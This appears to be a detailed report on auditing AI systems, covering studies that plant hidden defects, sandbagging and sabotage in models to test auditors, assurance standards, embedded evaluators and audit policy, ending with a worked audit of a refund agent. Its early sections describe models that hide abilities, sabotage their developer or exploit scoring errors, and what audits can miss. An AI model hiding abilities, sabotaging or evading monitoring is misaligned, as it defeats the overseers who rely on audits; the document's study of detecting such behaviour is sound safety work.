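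Access to a model's internals should help most when the model's own explanations are useless. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 models that use a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, the best white-box tools raised the investigator's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and several others gave no reliable benefit.

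How researchers plant a defect also affects whether white-box tools reveal it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods of planting the same harmless habits. The researchers adjusted the training to make the habits about equally strong, but the tools' success still varied widely. Habits were often hardest to detect when the researchers built them into one of the model's original training stages, which is more realistic than adding them afterwards.

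*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) tested an AI auditor on 163 models with planted medical biases. The auditor recognised biases about race most easily and those about age least easily. All three white-box tools helped with race, but honesty steering worsened the results for age. The paper also found that planting a defect can damage a model's general abilities, and that this damage is associated with how much the tools reveal. The detection rate for planted defects may therefore be higher or lower than the rate for natural ones.

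### Auditors who can see the training data

The AuditBench investigator had no access to the training data. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI auditor the fine-tuning data and the model before and after fine-tuning. The auditor had to judge whether somebody had fine-tuned the model to be harmful. It audited eight harmful and five harmless cases, 20 times each. The researchers set the threshold for an accusation so that the auditor would make a false one in about 1% of its audits of harmless cases.

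| What the auditor could use | Harmful cases detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuning data | 23.1% |
| Both | 20.3% |
| Both, plus data summaries, tailored safety tests and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

The data helped far more than questions alone, because the auditor could use it to decide what to ask. But the percentages are imprecise. Only 100 audits were of harmless cases, so a 1% false positive rate depends on a single audit. When the auditor couldn't run code, it detected 4.2% of harmful cases at that rate and 59.5% at a 5% false positive rate.

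Giving an auditor more data can make an audit worse. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of a model trained to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers during training. Invented documents in its pre-training data described those errors. An AI auditor that could search only the pre-training data often found the documents almost immediately. It did worse when it could also search data from later stages, because it expected to find the cause in the later data and mostly searched there.

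The researchers also tested a new white-box tool that translates activations into text. It let the auditor identify the cause without any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably done. The result comes from a single model, so it gives little indication of how often the tool would work on other defects.

### Human auditors and models without a defect

AuditBench measures only detection, because every model in it has a defect and an investigator can make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty. Two studies with human auditors also included models without the defect.

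*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a team had 160 person-hours to examine five models, two of which hid some of their abilities. The team classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the two that hid abilities and wrongly flagged all three harmless models, some of which had odd habits meant to mislead the team. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two of the five right, fewer than the three it would have got right by declaring every model harmless.

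Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a much better result. Within two hours, a researcher at Anthropic working with an AI auditor correctly identified three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. The AI auditor's report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Some of its roughly 2,100 test conversations contained clear evidence against the other two saboteurs, but the averages and overall summary obscured it. The researcher found this evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

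These saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, which probably explains much of the difference from Taylor and colleagues' result. The samples are also tiny. An audit method that detected only 37% of defects would still find all three about 5% of the time. A method that wrongly accused 78% of harmless models would also clear both harmless models about 5% of the time.

### What "we found nothing" means

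Suppose that 20 of every 100 refund agents have a hidden defect, and that an audit finds 58% of such defects and never raises a false alarm. It will find the defect in 11.6 of the 20 agents and miss it in 8.4. The other 80 agents also pass, so the share of passing agents that have a defect is

8.4 / (80 + 8.4) = 9.5%.

A clean result therefore reduces the probability of a defect from 20% to 9.5%. The probability falls only to about 14% with the 35.5% detection rate of ordinary conversation. An audit would have to find about 96% of defects to bring it down to 1%.

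False alarms make both a flag and a clean result less informative. If the audit also flags 30% of the agents without a defect, 24 of the 35.6 flagged agents have no defect, and the probability of a defect after a clean result rises from 9.5% to 13%.

Repeating the audit may help less than it seems. If an audit missed 40% of defects and each miss were pure chance, three audits in a row would miss only 6%. But some defects are consistently harder to find. Suppose that two defects are equally common and that an audit finds one 94% of the time and the other 27% of the time, like the animal-welfare and agreement habits in AuditBench. The average detection rate is again about 60%, but three audits in a row will miss

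(0.06³ + 0.73³) / 2 ≈ 20%

of defects. Changing the method may help more than repeating it, since an investigator with Petri often recognised the agreement habit that ordinary conversation missed.

An auditor who wants to know how often a method finds defects in refund agents could ask the supplier to make 30 copies of version 2.3, each with a different planted defect, such as favouring journalists or refusing customers who write in poor English. If colleagues who don't know what the defects are find 17 of them, the auditor can write: "We found no hidden behaviour in version 2.3. In a trial, the same method found 17 of 30 planted defects (57%; 95% interval: 39–73%)."

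## From test results to an audit opinion

The refund agent's auditor now has several results, including a success rate for October, a search of the supplier's files and a comparison of the live agent's replies with those of the tested version. The retailer needs a conclusion about each of the supplier's three claims, and an indication of how far it can rely on each conclusion. Accountants already have rules for this step. Many of them follow ISAE 3000, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, when they check something other than a company's past financial statements, such as its carbon emissions. They call this work assurance.

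### Claim, criteria, evidence and materiality

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor needs both a claim and criteria, which are the rules for deciding whether the claim is true. The people who rely on the auditor's conclusion must be able to see the criteria. For claim B, the criteria are the written refund policy and the agreement that a referral to staff counts as correct only if the policy requires it.

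The standard requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliable criteria lead different auditors to the same verdict on the same case. The retailer can check this, because two employees decide each test case separately. If they often disagree, the policy is too vague to audit against. Criteria might not be neutral if somebody chooses them after seeing the results, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors record their questions, measures and thresholds in advance. The supplier's sentence about sourcing its data "responsibly" has no criteria, so an auditor who follows ISAE 3000 should decline to give a conclusion about it.

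The auditor then collects evidence and judges whether it is sufficient, relevant and trustworthy. ISAE 3000 also requires auditors to ask the company for written statements, but these cannot replace other evidence. A signed letter from the supplier denying that it used the retailer's conversations would not settle claim A.

Finally, the auditor has to decide which errors are material, meaning that they could reasonably change a decision that the report's readers make. A single conversation containing a customer's address is material to claim A because the retailer might have to inform that customer, but a one-cent rounding error in a refund is not material to claim B. The auditor should agree on such limits with the retailer before testing, since a supplier may argue afterwards that any error found is trivial.

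### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and states the conclusion directly: "In our opinion, version 2.3 handled at least 90% of October's requests correctly."

For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only whether anything looked wrong: "Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that version 2.3 handled fewer than 90% of October's requests correctly." An auditor could honestly write this sentence after 600 test requests or after 60, so the standard requires a summary of the work behind it. If something suggests a material error, the auditor has to investigate until they can judge whether there is one.

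Neither level of assurance corresponds to a percentage. The test of claim B has a 5% risk of supporting the claim for an agent whose true rate is exactly 90%, but that figure covers only chance in the sampling of test cases. The answer key may also contain mistakes, or the agent may have recognised the test. The auditor has to judge these risks too before offering reasonable assurance.

The risk is much higher for hidden behaviour. In the earlier example, the search cleared a defective agent in about 8 of every 100 audits. Few auditors would call that acceptably low, so a search that finds no hidden behaviour justifies limited assurance at most.

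If the auditor finds an error or cannot get enough evidence, the conclusion changes:

| Situation | Conclusion under ISAE 3000 |
|---|---|
| Enough evidence, no material error | Unmodified: the claim stands |
| A material error in one part of the claim | Qualified: the claim stands "except for" that part |
| Material errors that undermine the whole claim | Adverse: the claim is wrong |
| Too little evidence about one part | Qualified: the auditor excludes that part |
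| Too little evidence about most of the claim | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no conclusion |

A supplier that expects a bad result might prefer to refuse access, because a disclaimer is less embarrassing than an adverse conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. This would discourage refusals, but it could also lead an auditor to call a true claim false. It seems safer to give a disclaimer and state prominently what the auditor asked for, who refused it and what reason they gave.

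### What ISO certificates cover

The supplier might send the retailer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead of opening its files. This standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and procedures an organisation uses to control its work on AI. An annex lists possible controls, including several on the origin and quality of data. The organisation selects those that suit its risks and has to justify leaving others out. A certifier then checks that the management system meets the standard and that staff use the system.

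The certifier does not check claims A, B or C. The supplier could have a sound procedure for recording where its data came from and still download a mislabelled file that contains the retailer's chats. It could also measure the agent's success rate every month, find that it is 82%, record a plan to improve it and keep its certificate. A certificate may cover only one department or product, so the retailer should read the scope stated on it. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter check each year.

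ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, applies to the certifiers. It covers, among other things, the skills their auditors need and how long an audit should take. National accreditation bodies can use it to decide which certifiers to accredit. Accreditation makes it more likely that the certifier did its job properly, but adds no evidence about how the refund agent behaves.

The certificate can still help the auditor. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 should have records of its data sources and tests, written by staff at the time, and the auditor can ask for them.

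### Four AI Assurance Levels

ISAE 3000 applies to almost any subject, so it does not specify what an auditor of an AI developer needs to see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and more than 40 co-authors published in January 2026, tries to fill this gap with four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The levels apply mainly to whole companies that develop the most capable models. Several co-authors work for METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate such models, so they know the practical obstacles but would also benefit from more demand for audits.

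| Level | Evidence | Deception it could miss | Estimate of when it would be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months of queries to several versions of a model, with token probabilities, plus some internal documents and the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months, with grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews and repeats of some of the company's tests | Long-running concealment, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
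| AAL-3, high | Several years, with white-box access to all models, the training data, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring system, collusion between several parties, compromised chips | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, with tamper-evident logs, inspection of chips, unannounced visits and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

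At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. The paper gives an example conclusion that evaluators found no evidence, in three weeks of queries, that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could report that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. They should notice if the company was careless or selected favourable results, but they still assume that it isn't actively lying and that the samples are typical.

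The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It gives very uncertain cost estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, partly for technical reasons. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor has to account for all of a company's computing power, which is difficult to do well. The auditor also needs trustworthy records of training, but existing systems for producing them are too slow, require the developer to publish everything, or run on computers the developer controls. Running evaluations inside sealed-off hardware can protect both sides' secrets, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this only on small systems that were not in service. At AAL-4, auditors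 would also have to check the chips for tampering, which involves destroying some of them.

AAL-3 audits also face organisational obstacles, because they require several accredited auditors, payment from someone other than the company under audit, and an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself. By the paper's estimate, specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time employees working on the safety of frontier models. The estimate of early 2027 for AAL-3 now looks optimistic. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) still described a field with no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

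The names of the assurance levels can cause confusion. AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", like the lower level in ISAE 3000, but the paper concedes that some standards in other fields wouldn't count AAL-1 work as an audit at all. The access an auditor needs also depends on the claim. Observing the agent's decisions can be enough for reasonable assurance on claim B, but not on claim A. An auditor should therefore state a level of assurance for each claim, since a single level for the whole report would be too high for some claims or too low for others.

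### When a finding should expire

*Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. The paper proposes that auditors list the conditions under which each finding holds, such as the model version and the safety settings. If one of these conditions changes materially, the finding should lapse or drop to a lower level of assurance until somebody has reviewed it.

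How often auditors need to repeat an examination depends on how quickly its subject changes. A company's management and safety culture change slowly, so the paper suggests examining them once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident should trigger a separate review. Auditors need automatic monitoring for behaviour that can change from day to day.

The difficulty is to decide which changes are material. Auditors have no agreed threshold for AI systems, and if every small edit cancelled a finding, the finding would be useless to a buyer. For the refund agent, the auditor can calculate one of the limits. In the earlier example, the agent got 95% of ordinary requests right but only 60% of gift returns. If gift returns make up a share g of requests, the success rate is

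95% − g × 35%.

This falls below 90% once g is more than about 14%. Because the 60% came from a small sample, the auditor might set the limit at 10%. The finding about claim B would then lapse in any month when gift returns exceeded that limit, even if the supplier had changed nothing.

### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year sees finished models and whatever files the company has kept. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different arrangement, in which each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting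 for other companies. According to Krywko, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings.

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who wants auditors to sample real use, calls Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Anthropic's plan would partly provide this, since the company says embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees.

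But Chiodo expects evaluators who work beside those employees to go to staff drinks on Fridays, make friends and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". This objection is hard to answer because evaluators need long conversations with staff to understand a company, and friendships form through those same conversations. Companies and evaluators could reduce the risk by rotating evaluators, having them work part of the time at their own employer's offices, and having their conclusions reviewed by a second team that never meets the staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes a waiting period before people move between an AI company and its auditor, in either direction.

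The two critics also object to Anthropic's right to redact. The company may remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, although Amodei has ruled out removing a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves such a right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

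Some redaction is necessary, since a report that explained how to steal a model would be dangerous to publish. But Amodei's rule is hard to enforce because a finding can be both unfavourable and security-sensitive, such as a serious weakness in the protection of a model's weights. Someone outside the company therefore has to see what it removed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has read the unredacted version of a safety document and said publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests sending full reports to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and settling disputes over redactions by arbitration.

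Anthropic has since begun to carry out the plan. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment. Six people are too few to match every development role at a company of Anthropic's size. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because a role without one can't be audited.

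*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejected the idea before the team arrived, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the AI companies and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Anthropic's stated criteria for evaluators include expertise and financial independence, but financial independence does not rule out close friendships with a company's employees.

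The point about authority is the most serious. Anthropic can end an arrangement it entered voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot dismiss a government supervisor. New legislation could change this, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes legislation that would include both auditing and embedded evaluators. Until such a law exists, the METR team can discover and publish a good deal, but only with Anthropic's continued consent.

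### Who pays auditors and who accredits them

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, AI evaluators currently get their money from philanthropy and from the companies they evaluate. A rule that the fee must not depend on the result removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the evaluator may still hope for another contract or access to the next model.

Accountants also limit their dependence on any one client, typically to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Auditors who specialise in frontier AI would find this difficult because they have so few possible clients. A firm that audited six developers for equal fees, and did nothing else, would get about 17% of its income from each.

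There is some evidence that changing who pays auditors can help. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment does not show how much the payment mattered on its own. A factory's emissions are also easier to measure twice than an AI company's safety practices.

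*Frontier AI Auditing* lists similar options for AI, including a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator and payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. It does not choose between them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed rules that would require developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent companies from shopping for the most lenient one.

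Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, and Accenture is to evaluate Anthropic's models. The money could ease the shortage of evaluators. But Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in buyers trusting the technology. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a strict boundary between auditing and consulting for this reason. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

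The retailer pays for the audit of the refund agent, so the auditor has no reason to please the supplier. But the retailer might welcome a bad result if it wants a lower price, or a good one if the manager who chose the agent also commissioned the audit. A fixed fee and thresholds agreed in advance protect against both pressures.

Accreditation is less developed than payment. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme with separate qualifications for fields such as biosecurity, and an oversight body that could inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. Its model is the PCAOB, the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the Enron scandal. No such body exists for AI audits, but evaluators have begun to write standards. METR, Transluce and six other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its AEF-1 standard requires evaluators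 to disclose conflicts of interest.

### The White House Accord and state laws

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

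By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date, it is to announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also "aim" to have had an independent board committee review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

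Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, makes the more basic criticism that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In Desai's example, a firm helps a developer design its safety controls, agrees to a narrow audit scope and then gives those controls a favourable report. Two developers could both keep their promise even if one had a far more rigorous audit than the other.

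Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain business if the accord required accredited auditors. Her main point still holds, since Anthropic, which signed the accord and pays for evaluations, also says that standards for access and reporting are missing. Her commercial interest matters more when she recommends a remedy. Accreditation shows that a firm follows proper procedures, but not that it can find a hidden behaviour in a model. She accepts that assurance firms and technical evaluators each lack some of the other's skills, and cites a joint service from the American accountants' institute AICPA and the certification company AIUC as a promising way to combine them. The service adds quarterly technical tests of AI agents to an ordinary examination of a company's controls.

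Some US states have gone further than the accord and passed laws. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes measures from 2026. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised legislators on the Illinois bill and testified in favour of the Californian bills.

- **Illinois:** SB 315 requires developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year. It also regulates the auditors' access, how long companies keep the results and what they must publish.
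- **California:** SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for auditors. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone who is not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.
- **Virginia:** HB 797 tells a legislative commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

Illinois has made audits compulsory, while California is deciding who may carry them out. Both steps are needed, because a compulsory audit by an unqualified firm is worth little. Illinois's yearly audits are better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models, which may change many times between audits. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for signatories to have independent external evaluations, to the extent that they can find qualified evaluators.

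None of these rules requires anyone to audit a refund agent. But the coalition's description of AB 1405 does not limit the ban to frontier models, so a firm that audits the agent in California might have to register.

### The finished audit of the refund agent

Suppose the supplier lets the auditor inspect its fine-tuning files and logs, and query both the agent and the supplier's copy of the underlying model for token probabilities. The supplier doesn't give access to the servers that handle live requests, and the developer of the underlying model refuses access to its training data. The table shows the outcome, with invented results. Claim A has three rows because the evidence differs for each part.

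| Claim | Tests | Access needed | Result | Wording the result permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no retailer conversations in the fine-tuning data | Search for exact copies, edited copies and return codes; repeat of the fine-tuning | Outside-the-box (files and logs) and the weights | No matches in 30,000 dialogues; the repeat produced similar but not identical weights | "We found none of the retailer's conversations in the declared fine-tuning files. Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the supplier used other files, but we could have missed a few undeclared conversations." |
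| A: no retailer conversations in the underlying model's training data | Comparison of 100 real return codes with codes the retailer never issued | Token probabilities | No sign of training (p = 0.41) | "We give no conclusion, because the model's developer refused us access to its training data. Our test of return codes found no trace of the conversations but could have missed them." |
| A: no benchmark questions in the training data | New questions of similar difficulty; comparison of the published order of questions with 99 random orders | Black-box, plus token probabilities for the order test | 92% of 500 published questions right, 81% of 200 new ones; the published order ranked 38th of 100 | "We could not establish whether benchmark questions were in the training data. The agent scored 11 points lower on new questions, which is consistent with contamination." |
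| B: at least 90% of requests handled correctly | 600 random requests from October | A copy of the agent and the order database; the retailer's records | 558 correct | "In our opinion, version 2.3 reaches the prescribed decision and amount for at least 90% of requests like those of October 2026. It did so for 558 of 600 (93%; 95% interval: 91–95%)." |
| C: the model in service is the tested one | Comparison of 250 live replies with 250 saved ones; four weekly runs of 100 control requests | Black-box, through ordinary customer accounts | No detectable difference; 92 to 94 control requests right each week | "Nothing came to our attention between 5 and 26 November to suggest that another model was in service. We could have missed a closely related model, or one that answered a tenth of requests." |

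Only the conclusion on claim B offers reasonable assurance. The conclusion on claim C offers limited assurance because the supplier did not give the auditor access to the live servers. The auditor has to disclaim an opinion on claim A as a whole because two of its three parts lack enough evidence. The drop in score on new benchmark questions was a warning sign, so the auditor ran the order test. That test can miss leaks, and the auditor could not determine whether the benchmark had leaked without the underlying model's training data.

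The auditor should also report two earlier findings that don't affect the verdicts. When given 100 requests five times each, the agent got only 75 of them right every time. The search for hidden behaviour found nothing, but the same method had found only 17 of 30 planted defects in a trial.

Before finishing the report, the auditor should show the supplier a draft so the supplier can correct factual errors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends recording the supplier's objections and how the auditor dealt with them. The supplier may also want to advertise the result. "Independently audited" would be true but misleading, because a buyer might assume the audit covered the training data. The contract should therefore let the supplier publish only a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

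The report also needs an expiry clause, for example: "Our conclusions on claims B and C apply to version 2.3 with the instructions, tools and settings in use in October 2026. They lapse if the supplier changes any of these, if the retailer changes its refund policy, if gift returns exceed 10% of a month's requests, or if the agent gets 88 or fewer of the 100 weekly control requests right."
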